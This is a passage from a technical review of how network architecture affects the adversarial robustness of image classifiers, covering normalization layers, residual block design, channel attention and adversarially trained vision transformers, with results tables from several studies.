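Both changes restored nearly all the lost robustness. With separate sets, however, someone has to choose which one to use at test time. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained a similar network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. With the clean set, it classified 94.9% of clean images correctly but only 0.1% under AutoAttack. With the adversarial set, it scored 82.8% on clean images and 46.2% under AutoAttack.

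Images reach a deployed network without labels showing whether someone has altered them. A detector could choose between the clean and adversarial sets, but an attacker could then try to fool the detector too and steer the image to the clean set. Always using the adversarial set is safe, but it gives up most of the clean accuracy that the second set was supposed to provide. Group normalization doesn't require this choice, and in Xie and Yuille's experiment it also had higher clean accuracy than the other robust option.

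Xie and Yuille noted exceptions to their finding. A network with ordinary batch normalization could train on a mixture and stay robust if the budget was 8/255, or if the dataset was small and simple, such as CIFAR-10. They suggested that the two domains are closer in these cases. Later results make the CIFAR-10 exception doubtful. With shared normalization and a budget of 8/255, the network of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues scored 49.75% under a 10-step PGD attack but only 7.03% under AutoAttack, so most of its apparent robustness came from gradient masking.

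Signs of the same problem appeared on ImageNet. The accuracy of Xie and Yuille's mixture-trained networks kept falling as the attack took more steps, while that of the network trained only on adversarial images leveled off. When Xie and Yuille trained with a 5-step attack instead of a 30-step one, the mixture-trained network lost all its robustness and the other network lost only 3.3 points.

### Separate statistics, or separate scales and shifts

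Mixture batch normalization separates two things at once: the statistics, which the network computes from its inputs, and the scales and shifts, which it learns. Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) had already matched its performance with a few extra learned parameters for each kind of image and no separate statistics. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues then tested each part alone in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Wherever the network had two sets, they used the adversarial one at test time:

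| Statistics | Scales and shifts | Clean accuracy, ε = 8/255 (%) | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 (%) | AutoAttack, ε = 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 88.06 | 7.03 | 0.48 |
| Separate | Separate | 82.77 | 46.19 | 23.14 |
| Shared | Separate | 81.86 | 44.63 | 23.43 |
| Separate | Shared | 85.49 | 42.96 | 10.64 |

Separate scales and shifts restored nearly all the robustness at both budgets, even though the statistics still came from the mixture. This contradicts the claim that mixed statistics are the main obstacle. But separate statistics also helped a great deal, particularly at 8/255. There, the network with separate statistics reached 89.2% clean accuracy and 43.0% accuracy under AutoAttack when it used the clean statistics at test time, a better balance than full separation. At 16/255, the clean statistics gave no robustness.

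Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in the original evidence for two domains. Xie and Yuille had plotted the two sets of stored statistics and shown that they differed widely. But each set came from a network with its own scales and shifts, which alter the values reaching every later layer. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues recomputed both sets with the same scales and shifts, the difference almost disappeared.

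They concluded that the conflict is between classifying clean images accurately and resisting attacks. If so, any separate parameters might help, not only those in normalization layers. They kept one shared set of batch normalization layers and gave the network two final linear layers, one for each task. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the adversarial output layer scored 16.5% under AutoAttack, compared with 22.5% for separate normalization and 0.5% for a fully shared network.

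Changing the loss to penalize differences between the clean and adversarial predictions, much as TRADES does, worked even better. With shared batch normalization, the penalty raised the AutoAttack score from 0.48% to 23.60%, and clean accuracy was 68.9%, seven points higher than with separate normalization. Batch normalization can therefore work with a mixture of clean and adversarial images. In this experiment, the problem was training on both without requiring the predictions to agree.

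### How much the normalization parameters control

Vlaar (2025) notes in *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness* that the scales and shifts usually make up less than 0.2% of a network's trainable parameters. Yet the robustness of the network with two sets depended on which set was used. With the clean scales and shifts, accuracy under AutoAttack was zero or close to it, whichever images the statistics came from. With the adversarial scales and shifts, accuracy was 46.6% using statistics recomputed on clean images and 46.2% using statistics from adversarial images. The statistics had to be computed with the matching scales and shifts, and using the clean branch's stored statistics instead lowered accuracy to 9.2%.

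In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) tested adversarial training of the normalization layers alone on CIFAR-10. Adversarially fine-tuning just these layers gave moderate robustness when the network had first been trained ordinarily, but no meaningful robustness when its convolutions were random. Ordinary training apparently produces some features that a network can reweight into a more robust classifier.

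That does not extend to harder settings. Xie and Yuille did the same with an ordinarily trained ImageNet network and got 0% robust accuracy at their larger budget. They also tried the reverse, fine-tuning only the normalization layers of an adversarially trained network on clean images. This raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%, so robust convolutions also work fairly well on clean images. Zeise and Vlaar study the question more systematically by applying adversarial training or pretraining to only part of the network and varying how they optimize the normalization layers.

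### Removing normalization from adversarial training

If batch normalization works poorly on a mixture of clean and adversarial examples, another option is to remove it. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called NoFrost. On ImageNet with a budget of 8/255, NoFrost reached 74.06% clean accuracy and 23.56% accuracy under PGD, versus 59.28% and 13.57% for the comparison network with batch normalization.

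These gains are large, but the experiment compares two complete designs that differ in more than normalization. NoFrost builds on normalizer-free networks, which use other methods to stay trainable. One is weight standardization, which rescales each filter's weights to a fixed mean and variance instead of rescaling its outputs.

Giving clean loss more weight would raise clean accuracy in almost any network, so part of the 15-point clean gain could come from the loss unless both networks used the same mix of clean and adversarial loss. The extra weight would not normally raise robust accuracy too, so it is a less likely explanation for the 10-point gain under PGD. However, PGD may overstate the robustness of any network trained on such a mix, given how far the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network above fell under AutoAttack.

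In a study of more than a thousand residual networks, Huang, Lu and colleagues found that batch normalization gave better robustness than group, layer or instance normalization. This does not directly contradict NoFrost, because they did not test networks without normalization. They also used smaller images and built on wide residual networks, a design that had developed together with batch normalization. Alternatives substituted in the same position, with the same learning rate and weight decay, may not perform at their best.

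Batch normalization can work when training uses only adversarial images. In Xie and Yuille's experiments, a batch-normalized network trained this way was as robust as the group-normalized network trained on both clean and adversarial images. Batch normalization can also work on such mixtures if the loss penalizes disagreement between the network's predictions on clean and adversarial images. A penalty of this kind was enough to make shared batch normalization work on CIFAR-10. TRADES, which Huang, Lu and colleagues used for most of their training, also uses clean images and includes such a penalty.

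The type of loss therefore explains more of the conflict than the presence of clean images. For plain PGD training or TRADES, there is little reason to give up batch normalization. For a simple average of clean and adversarial losses, group normalization or a normalizer-free design is the safer choice. A cleaner test would be to train normalized and normalizer-free networks with all three losses, tune each one separately and measure their robustness with AutoAttack.

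### Exponential sensitivity in deep networks

Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that the Lipschitz constant of a normalized network can grow exponentially with depth, even when the weights cannot amplify their inputs. This result revives the idea that batch normalization makes deep networks unstable.

The basic mechanism can occur with only two channels. Suppose they have nearly equal values for every image, differing by about a hundredth of their size. If the next layer computes their sum and their difference, the sum is about 200 times as large as the difference. The difference barely varies, so normalization divides it by a small standard deviation and makes it as large as the sum. A perturbation that alters the difference therefore grows about 200 times as much as one that alters the sum.

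The theorem treats a whole batch as one input, a matrix X with a row for each image and a column for each feature. Each of the m layers multiplies X by an orthogonal matrix, which only rotates or reflects it, and then divides every column by its length. This is batch normalization without the subtraction of the mean. For suitable weights there are two batches X₀ and Y₀ such that

$$\frac{\|F(X_0)-F(Y_0)\|}{\|X_0-Y_0\|}\;\ge\; C\,e^{\kappa m}$$

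where F is the network and C and κ are positive constants. The proof has four steps:

1. Choose X₀ so that its columns are almost parallel. The batch is then nearly flat in some directions, and its smallest singular value is a tiny number √ε.
2. Flatten it completely by setting that singular value to zero. The result is Y₀, at a distance of √ε from X₀.
3. Choose the rotations so that each layer spreads the first batch more evenly over all directions, by at least a fixed factor each time. After m layers it is almost evenly spread, even if ε was exponentially small.
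4. The second batch stays flat, because rotating a matrix and rescaling its columns cannot add a missing dimension. An evenly spread batch is always at least some fixed distance √d from a flat one.

The distance has then grown from √ε to at least √d, which gives the exponential ratio. Soleymani and colleagues extended the result to normalization with mean subtraction and to ReLU networks. They also showed that a linear classifier on top can give the two batches opposite labels, each with a clear margin.

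The statistics in this proof change with the input. In a deployed network they are frozen, and an attacker can usually alter one image without touching the others, so the theorem does not apply as stated. Its construction does carry over, though. Suppose the network stores the column lengths that it computed for X₀. Every layer is then a fixed linear map, and together they multiply the input by a single matrix A. Since A turns X₀ into the final batch Xₘ,

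$$X_0A=X_m \quad\Rightarrow\quad A=X_0^{-1}X_m$$

The inverse of X₀ stretches one direction by 1/√ε, and Xₘ shrinks no direction by more than a factor of √d. A perturbation of a single image along the stretched direction therefore grows by at least √(d/ε), which is the ratio in the theorem. Freezing the statistics doesn't remove the instability if the stored values come from data that barely vary in some direction.

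It does make the instability easier to detect. The stored divisors are known, so anyone can include them in a layer-by-layer bound like the one for the last stage of WRN-34-10. A bound based on the weights alone would leave out the growth.

Trained networks may not behave this way. In the experiments of Soleymani and colleagues, the constructed pairs separated exponentially with depth, but the ratio for random pairs of nearby inputs stayed almost flat, even at the 95th percentile. The weights in the construction also came from a search for the rotations that spread the batch most evenly, which training does not optimize for.

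They looked for the effect in real networks by adding random noise to images. In a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, noise confined to the image's own row and column patterns did less harm than pixel noise of equal energy. On MNIST, normalized networks stayed accurate at low noise levels but failed more abruptly than networks without normalization as the noise increased. These results fit the theory only loosely, because the experiments treat a single picture as the nearly flat matrix, whereas in the proof each row of the matrix is a separate image. The experiments also use random noise and ordinary training, while adversarial training directly penalizes large responses to small perturbations.

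## Residual blocks: layer order, convolution type and channel attention

Designers can reorder the layers of a residual block, split its convolutions or reweight its channels while keeping the network almost the same size. Together, such changes have added about three percentage points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Some have worked well on one dataset and badly on another.

### Three kinds of block

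The two 3 × 3 convolutions in a basic block with w channels need 2 × 9w² = 18w² weights. A typical bottleneck block reduces 4w channels to w with a 1 × 1 convolution, applies a 3 × 3 convolution, and restores the 4w channels with another 1 × 1 convolution, so it needs 4w² + 9w² + 4w² = 17w² weights. It has about as many weights as the basic block, but its shortcut carries four times as many channels. An inverted bottleneck instead adds channels before the 3 × 3 convolution and removes them afterwards.

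Each block can also apply its activations before or after the convolutions. In the original order, post-activation, normalization and ReLU follow each convolution, and the last ReLU comes after the addition:

$$x_{l+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_l+F(x_l)\big)$$

Wide residual networks use pre-activation, which places normalization and ReLU before each convolution. The block applies nothing after the addition, so the shortcut passes its input on unchanged.

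Huang, Lu and colleagues trained networks with all three blocks in both orders on CIFAR-10, at four sizes ranging from the depth and width of WRN-28-10 to those of WRN-70-16. Pre-activation made networks with the basic block substantially more robust. The order mattered much less for the other two blocks, although pre-activation helped slightly in large bottleneck networks and small inverted bottleneck ones. Among the pre-activation networks, the basic block did best at small sizes and the bottleneck at large ones.

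On ImageNet, Peng and colleagues varied the ratio of channels in the 3 × 3 convolution to channels in the block's output, while keeping the network near 26 million parameters. The ratio is 1/4 in ResNet-50, and any value above 1 gives an inverted bottleneck. Robust accuracy was highest at 1/4 or 1/2 and fell sharply as the ratio rose to 4. But a ratio of 4 in the first two stages and 1/4 in the last two did better than 1/4 throughout, so the inverted bottleneck seems harmful mainly in the late stages.

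Transformers use fewer activations per block than convolutional networks, and some newer convolutional designs copy this. In *Robust Principles*, Peng and colleagues removed activations from ResNet-50, which has three per block. Removing the first activation lowered robust accuracy by only 0.25 points, but removing the last lowered it by 3.5. With one activation left, robust accuracy averaged 24.8%, compared with 30.6% for the full block. These experiments don't test pre-activation, which moves the activations without removing any.

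### From the basic block to RobustResBlock

Huang, Lu and colleagues improved the bottleneck block in three steps. The first was grouped convolution, which splits the channels into groups and convolves each group separately. With g groups, a 3 × 3 convolution needs only 9w²/g weights, and the designer can spend the savings elsewhere. The second was hierarchical convolution, which also splits the channels but passes each group's output on to the next group:

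$$y_i=K_i\,(x_i+y_{i-1})$$

Here xᵢ is the i-th group of channels, Kᵢ its convolution and yᵢ its output. Later groups have passed through several convolutions in a row, so they depend on a larger area of the image. The third step was a modified channel attention, which multiplies each channel by a factor computed from the whole image.

The table gives accuracy under the 40-step Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, with the standard deviation between runs. Each row adds one change to the row above. All five networks have 262 to 270 million parameters and use about 39 billion operations per image. The last column combines the standard deviations of the two rows being compared by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

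| Block | Robust accuracy (%) | Gain (points) | Combined spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 54.52 ± 0.13 | – | – |
| Bottleneck | 55.07 ± 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| + grouped convolution, 4 groups | 55.53 ± 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| + hierarchical convolution, 8 groups | 56.94 ± 0.27 | 1.41 | 0.37 |
| + residual channel attention | 57.78 ± 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.28 |

The total gain of 3.3 points is far larger than the spread. Hierarchical convolution contributed the most, with a gain nearly four times the combined spread. The bottleneck and channel attention each contributed about three times the spread.

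Grouped convolution is the doubtful step, because its gain is less than twice the spread between runs, and under PGD-20 accuracy rose only from 57.49% to 57.50%. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy by 0.2 points under the Carlini–Wagner attack but lowered it by 0.45 points under PGD-20. The spreads are rough estimates from a few runs, and the final block's standard deviation of 0.00 under PGD-20 is probably a coincidence.

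The relative gain from each step also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, switching to the bottleneck added 1.4 points under the Carlini–Wagner attack, more than any later step, and channel attention added only 0.3. Grouped convolution slightly reduced robustness when Huang, Lu and colleagues used it in the basic block.

The final design, RobustResBlock, improved on the basic block by about three points across network sizes. Under AutoAttack, the block alone added about 3 points and the paper's rule for dividing depth and width added about 2.5, but together they added just over 3.5.

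The gain also varied about threefold with the training loss. The smallest combined network, RobustResNet-A1, needs about as many operations as WRN-28-10 and has roughly half the parameters. Its lead over WRN-28-10 under PGD-20 was 5.2 points after plain PGD training, 2.8 after TRADES and 1.7 after MART.

### Squeeze-and-excitation

The usual form of channel attention in convolutional networks is squeeze-and-excitation. It first averages each of the C channels over all positions, which gives a list z of C numbers. Two small layers then turn this list into one multiplier per channel:

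$$s=\sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1z)\big),\qquad \tilde u_c=s_c\,u_c$$

where u_c is channel c, ũ_c is the reweighted channel, and σ is the logistic function, which keeps every multiplier between 0 and 1. W₁ reduces the C numbers to C/r, and W₂ expands them to C again, so the module has about 2C²/r weights. A smaller reduction ratio r makes the module larger.

In ordinary training, this module usually improves accuracy. Huang, Lu and colleagues, in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness (Supplementary Materials)*, tested several placements of it in the large bottleneck network, using TRADES on CIFAR-10:

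| Placement (r = 16) | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) | Carlini–Wagner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.47 | 57.49 | 55.07 |
| After the block's last convolution | 84.56 | 56.87 | 54.52 |
| After the 3 × 3 convolution | 85.26 | 57.10 | 54.77 |
| On the shortcut | 85.20 | 57.04 | 54.94 |
| Before the block | 85.81 | 57.31 | 55.32 |
| After the last convolution, with an extra shortcut | 85.75 | 57.86 | 55.95 |

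Placing the module after the last convolution, as is standard, lowered all three accuracies even though it added 31 million parameters. Placing it before the block gave mixed results. Only the version with an extra shortcut around the module, which Huang, Lu and colleagues call residual SE, improved both measures of robustness. Most of the other differences are small enough that they could be partly due to chance.

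Huang, Lu and colleagues suggest that the standard module suppresses or amplifies some channels too strongly. The extra shortcut changes the output to

$$\tilde u_c=u_c+s_c\,u_c=(1+s_c)\,u_c$$

Each multiplier now lies between 1 and 2, so the module cannot switch a channel off. The shortcut also limits what an attacker can gain by changing the multipliers. If a perturbation raises a multiplier from 0.10 to 0.15 in the standard module, the channel becomes 50% stronger. With the extra shortcut, the same change raises the multiplier from 1.10 to 1.15, an increase of 4.5%. This may be why the shortcut helps, although the experiments don't isolate the cause.

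Peng and colleagues found the opposite for the standard module on ImageNet. They placed it after the 3 × 3 convolution of a ResNet-50 with r = 4 and trained against a one-step attack. Robust accuracy rose from 30.6% to 32.6%, and clean accuracy from 56.1% to 57.8%. The module added 2.2 million parameters, which could explain part of the gain. It still added 1.75 points to an improved network when they narrowed the other layers to offset its parameters. When they trained a similar pair of networks three times each, the gain was 1.5 points with a combined spread of about 0.35.

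The RegNetX and RegNetY families of convolutional networks provide further evidence, since the main difference between them is that RegNetY uses squeeze-and-excitation. Under the same one-step training, the RegNetY with 39 million parameters reached 40.2% and the RegNetX with 40 million reached 36.9%.

Peng and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the reduction ratio, since Huang, Lu and colleagues tested the standard module only at r = 16. To check, they trained a WRN-22-10 on CIFAR-10 with plain PGD training and measured its accuracy under AutoAttack:

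| Reduction ratio r | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No module | 83.82 | 48.38 |
| 2 | 86.95 | 49.14 |
| 4 | 86.75 | 49.13 |
| 8 | 86.48 | 49.11 |
| 16 | 84.97 | 48.89 |
| 32 | 83.61 | 48.20 |
| 64 | 82.90 | 47.44 |

Large ratios do seem harmful, but the ratio can't be the whole explanation. At r = 16, the module helped by half a point here but hurt in the other study on the same dataset. The residual version also worked about as well at r = 64 as at r = 16.

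Several other differences between the two CIFAR-10 experiments could matter. Peng and colleagues used basic blocks, plain PGD training and a network of 27 million parameters, while Huang, Lu and colleagues used bottleneck blocks, TRADES and 265 million parameters. To separate the effects of these differences, a study would have to train the same networks on both datasets with no module, the standard module and the residual version. It would also have to test both modules at ratios of 4 and 16, use both losses, match parameter counts and evaluate several training runs with AutoAttack.

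The standard module with r = 4 is a reasonable choice for ImageNet, where the gains are larger and repeated runs support them. On CIFAR-10 the effects are mostly below one point, and the residual version is the safer choice for large bottleneck networks trained with TRADES.

### Kernel size and dilation

Larger convolution kernels let each unit draw on more of the image but need more weights. In ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Peng and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose from 30.4% with 3 × 3 kernels to 32.8% with 5 × 5 and 34.7% with 7 × 7. The number of parameters rose from 26 million to 46 million and then 76 million.

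Larger kernels were a poor use of parameters. When Peng and colleagues enlarged their improved network from 26 to 46 million parameters, 5 × 5 kernels gave 41.0%, less than extra width or depth gave at the same size. At 104 million, 7 × 7 kernels gave 40.7%, worse than the 46-million-parameter network they started from and three points below a wider network of the same size.

Huang, Lu and colleagues tried all 64 combinations of 3 × 3, 5 × 5, 7 × 7 and 9 × 9 kernels across three stages, and larger kernels did not reliably help. They then enlarged the input images to test whether low resolution was the reason. Larger kernels began to help noticeably at 128 × 128 pixels, especially on Tiny-ImageNet, but every network was less robust on enlarged images than on smaller ones. They kept 3 × 3 kernels.

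Dilation leaves gaps between the positions a kernel reads, so the kernel covers a larger area without adding weights. A 3 × 3 kernel with dilation 2 spans a 5 × 5 area but reads only nine positions in it. In ResNet-50, dilation 2 lowered robust accuracy from 30.4% to 28.4%, and dilation 3 lowered it to 28.0%. Peng and colleagues suggest that a larger area gives the attacker more pixels to exploit. However, dilation 2 lowered clean accuracy by 3.1 points, more than it lowered robust accuracy, so the network may have learned worse features. Hierarchical convolution also enlarges the area a block draws on, but it improved robustness on CIFAR-10.

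### The cumulative RobArch network

Peng and colleagues combined their best choices for ImageNet one at a time, adjusting the widths to stay near 26 million parameters. All the networks in this table had the same one-step training:

| Change | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.09 | 30.43 |
| Deeper, with a one-block last stage | 57.35 | 33.33 |
| Two groups in each 3 × 3 convolution | 57.98 | 33.94 |
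| Wider input layer and later downsampling | 57.82 | 34.86 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 60.57 | 36.61 |
| SiLU in place of ReLU | 62.04 | 39.48 |
| No normalization after the first convolution | 62.27 | 39.88 |

The extra depth and SiLU contributed most, at about 2.9 points each. The gains of 0.6 points from grouping and 0.4 points from removing a normalization layer are much less certain, because repeated runs of similar networks varied by up to 0.3 points. After full adversarial training, the final network scored 44.1% under AutoAttack, compared with 35.0% for ResNet-50.

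Changes that helped separately did not always help together. Using SiLU inside the squeeze-and-excitation module improved a network whose blocks used ReLU, but lowered robust accuracy by 1.2 points when the blocks also used SiLU. Each of three changes to the widths and groups of ResNet-50 raised robust accuracy to between 31.3% and 32.1% on its own, but all three together gave only 31.0%.

### Whether the shortcut itself helps

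Huang, Lu and colleagues chose residual networks partly because they considered it well established that shortcuts improve robustness, but the evidence is weaker than that. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that, among networks that label every pixel of an image, residual networks were more robust than VGG-style networks without shortcuts, even when the VGG networks had far more parameters. But these networks also differed in many other ways, and the paper leaves the effect of shortcuts an open question.

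Cazenavette, Murdock and Lucey (2020), in *Architectural Adversarial Robustness*, offer a theoretical reason. They treat a network as an approximate solution to a sparse coding problem, in which the input is reconstructed from a few patterns in a learned collection. Solutions are more stable when the patterns overlap less, and shortcuts lower the minimum overlap the architecture allows, though training may not reach it. In experiments without adversarial training, they also test a new method that repeatedly refines all the layers' outputs together.

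If this theory carried over to adversarial training, denser connections should help further. Peng and colleagues tested this in ResNet-50 by feeding each block the outputs of up to five preceding blocks. Using two preceding blocks gave an improvement of only 0.3 points, and the other versions gave none.

Shortcuts can also help an attacker who has no access to the target network and has to build the attack on a substitute. A residual block computes x + F(x), so its derivative is 1 + F′(x), where the 1 comes from the shortcut. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) introduces an attack that shrinks the F′ term, so that more of the gradient comes from the shortcuts. The resulting perturbations fool other networks more often. This result concerns shortcuts in the substitute network, so it doesn't show that shortcuts make an adversarially trained target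 weaker.

In the most direct test of the shortcut, Huang, Lu and colleagues removed it from the basic block and adversarially trained the rest of the network. They plot this network's accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack on the same scale as the residual networks' accuracy, from 50% to 55%, so the shortcut seems to add a few points at most.

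## Vision transformers and convolutional networks

Convolutions work on small neighborhoods of an image, while the self-attention in a vision transformer lets every part influence every other part from the first layer on. Early studies concluded that this design made transformers unusually robust. Later studies found that much of the apparent advantage came from the activation function and the training recipe, and that transformers are harder to train adversarially.

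### Patches and self-attention

ViT, the original vision transformer, cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, and a learned linear map turns them into a vector called a token. The network adds a vector that encodes the patch's position to each token. It also puts one extra token in the sequence, and that token's final value goes to the classifier.

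Self-attention then mixes the tokens. If X is a matrix with one token per row, a single attention head computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_Q\,(XW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{k}}\right)XW_V$$

The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V are learned, and k is the number of columns in W_Q. The product inside the brackets gives a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each row by its sum, which turns the row into positive weights that add up to 1. The new value of a token is a weighted average over all the tokens, with weights that depend on the image. A transformer block runs several heads in parallel, then applies a small fully connected network to each token separately. Each of these two steps has a shortcut connection around it.

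A convolution has the same sensitivity at every input because its weights are fixed. Self-attention does not, and Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that its sensitivity has no upper limit if the inputs can be arbitrarily large. Three tokens, each a single number, are enough to see why. Let their values be 0, s and −s, and set all the learned weights to 1. The first token's scores are all zero, so it gives each token a weight of 1/3 and its output is 0. A small change to the first token tilts the weights toward s or −s, and the further apart those two values are, the more the output moves. Its rate of change is

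$$\frac{2s^2}{3}+\frac13$$

where 2s²/3 is the variance of the three values. The rate is 1 for s = 1, about 67 for s = 10, and about 6,667 for s = 100.

Real image classifiers avoid the extreme case because pixel values are bounded and layer normalization rescales the tokens before they reach the attention layer. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) showed that, for bounded inputs, the Lipschitz constant grows at most in proportion to √n, where n is the number of tokens, and that this rate is tight for reasonable values of n. Halving the side of each patch quadruples the number of tokens and so doubles this bound. The bound also rises with the magnitude of the inputs (*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a 2026 review).

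Kim and colleagues also designed a version of attention whose Lipschitz constant is finite over all inputs. It scores two tokens by the distance between them instead of their dot product, and uses the same matrix for W_Q and W_K. But a finite constant can still be large, and these bounds do not show whether a trained transformer is more or less robust than a trained convolutional network.

### Early claims and a fairer comparison

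Early claims that transformers are more robust than CNNs came partly from unequal comparisons. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) notes that earlier studies had compared ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, to ViT-B, with about 86 million. The training data, augmentation and number of epochs often differed too.

One study compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters. After 100 epochs of ordinary training on ImageNet, the two had almost the same clean accuracy, 76.9% and 76.8%. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation of 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest change an 8-bit image can store, DeiT-S was more robust, with 22.1% accuracy to ResNet-50's 17.8%. At the usual perturbation budget of 4/255, both scored zero.

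Bai and colleagues then trained both networks against a one-step attack:

| Network | Activation | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-100 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50 | 40.32 | 35.50 |

The transformer led by nine points when each network used its usual activation function. Switching ResNet-50 to GELU, the transformer's activation function, eliminated the lead. The size of this effect probably depends on the weak training attack, as in the smooth-activation experiments of Xie and colleagues. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) reports a score of 33.18% for an ordinary ResNet-50 that another group trained against a three-step attack.

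The networks in the table still had different optimizers and augmentation, because neither trained well with the other's recipe. ResNet-50's training collapsed with AdamW, the usual optimizer for transformers. DeiT-S trained with ResNet-50's recipe, but its accuracy under PGD-100 fell by 8.4 points. A better recipe for either network could therefore break the tie.

The training recipe also accounted for a difference under another kind of attack, which pastes textured patches over up to a tenth of the image. After ordinary training, DeiT-S withstood this attack on 47.7% of images and ResNet-50 on only 19.7%. When Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with two of the transformer's augmentations, it reached 52.4%. The transformer still did better on naturally difficult and stylized images, which are not adversarial.

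### Why training collapses

Transformers usually need heavy augmentation to avoid overfitting. RandAugment distorts images at random, Mixup blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another. When Bai and colleagues combined all three with adversarial perturbations, DeiT-S reached only about 4% accuracy under a 5-step attack. They concluded that the training images had become too hard. Increasing the strength of the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised accuracy to about 44%.

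Other changes can prevent the collapse. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, trained the same network with heavy augmentation from the start and reached 32.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. They suspect this worked because they raised the learning rate to its full value over ten epochs instead of five.

*When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found a more basic instability on CIFAR-10. The gradients of ViT-B exploded at the start of adversarial training, and the network never did better than guessing. Clipping the gradient, which means shrinking it whenever its length exceeds 1, raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 10% to 48.3%. DeiT-S also needed clipping, but clipping made little difference to Swin-B, a transformer that works in stages like a convolutional network.

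Pretraining the models to classify ordinary ImageNet photographs mattered about as much, raising robust accuracy by about 16 points on average. Without pretraining, ViT-B underfit, reaching only about 30% robust accuracy even on its training images. Pretraining on a much larger set of 14 million images gave no further benefit.

Mo and colleagues also got better results from SGD, the usual optimizer for convolutional networks, than from AdamW. ViT-B scored 49.1% with SGD and at most 46.8% with AdamW. Bai and colleagues had poor results with SGD, but their transformer started from random weights. Pretraining and gradient clipping may remove the imbalance between gradients in different layers that normally makes SGD a poor choice for transformers.

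### Masking attention and patches

Mo and colleagues proposed two ways to weaken the training attack in the early epochs, both based on the transformer's structure. Suppose an attention layer A receives input z and the shortcut adds z back. The gradient through this step has the factor

$$u\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial z}+1$$

where u is normally 1. Attention random dropping sets u to 0 with probability p when computing the attack, so part of the gradient passes only through the shortcut. The probability falls from 1 to 0 over the first 5 to 20 epochs, after which training continues as usual.

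Perturbation random masking instead erases the current perturbation on a random share of the patches before each attack step. This share also falls from 1 to 0. While the share is 1, every step starts again from the clean image, so the perturbation never exceeds a single step of 2/255.

These are the AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10:

| Network | No masking (%) | Attention dropping (%) | Patch masking (%) | Both (%) |
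|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 43.62 | 45.45 | 45.68 | 45.99 |
| ViT-B | 49.06 | 49.65 | 50.01 | 50.03 |
| Swin-B | 46.89 | 44.38 | 47.25 | 47.50 |
| ConViT-B | 34.21 | 49.16 | 49.28 | 49.33 |

ConViT-B, a hybrid whose attention layers start out imitating convolutions, gained the most, at 15 points. Its clean accuracy also rose, from 61.5% to 85.8%, so its training had nearly failed without the masking. The other three networks gained between 0.6 and 2.4 points from both methods together. Part of those smaller gains may come from tuning, since Mo and colleagues chose the warm-up length separately for each network and method.

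### A theory of attention under attack

A theoretical result suggests one reason a weak early attack might help. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a network with one attention layer and a fixed linear output. In its artificial data, one patch of each image contains a signal vector μ that reveals the label, and the other patches contain only random noise with standard deviation σ. The attacker can move each patch by at most τ.

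When τ is at most about the length of μ divided by a logarithmic factor, training proceeds much as it would without an attack, and attention learns to favor the signal patch. When τ is larger but still below the length of μ, the attack cancels the difference between signal and noise in the attention updates, so the attention weights stay nearly equal and the transformer behaves like a linear model that averages its patches.

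In both cases the network can fit its training data almost perfectly under attack and still do well on new data, which is called benign overfitting. With enough dimensions and a strong enough signal, the robust test error is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\,C\,\frac{(\|\mu\|-\tau)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

for some constant C. The attack has the same effect on this limit as shortening the signal by τ. Suppose the exponent is −8 without an attack, which limits the error to 0.03%. An attack with τ equal to half the signal's length reduces the exponent to −2, and the limit rises to 13.5%. The linear case also needs more data or a stronger signal, and more training steps.

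This is consistent with Peng and Yang's theorem that exactly fitting noisy data harms robustness, because Zhang, Ding and colleagues assume that the labels are always correct and put the noise in irrelevant patches, where the network can fit it without much harm.

If strong attacks also prevent attention from learning in real transformers, a warm-up would let attention learn which patches are useful before the attacks become strong. But the theorem assumes a constant budget, so it does not test this explanation. Its data are also much simpler than photographs, in which several patches usually contain information about the label.

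### A lighter recipe

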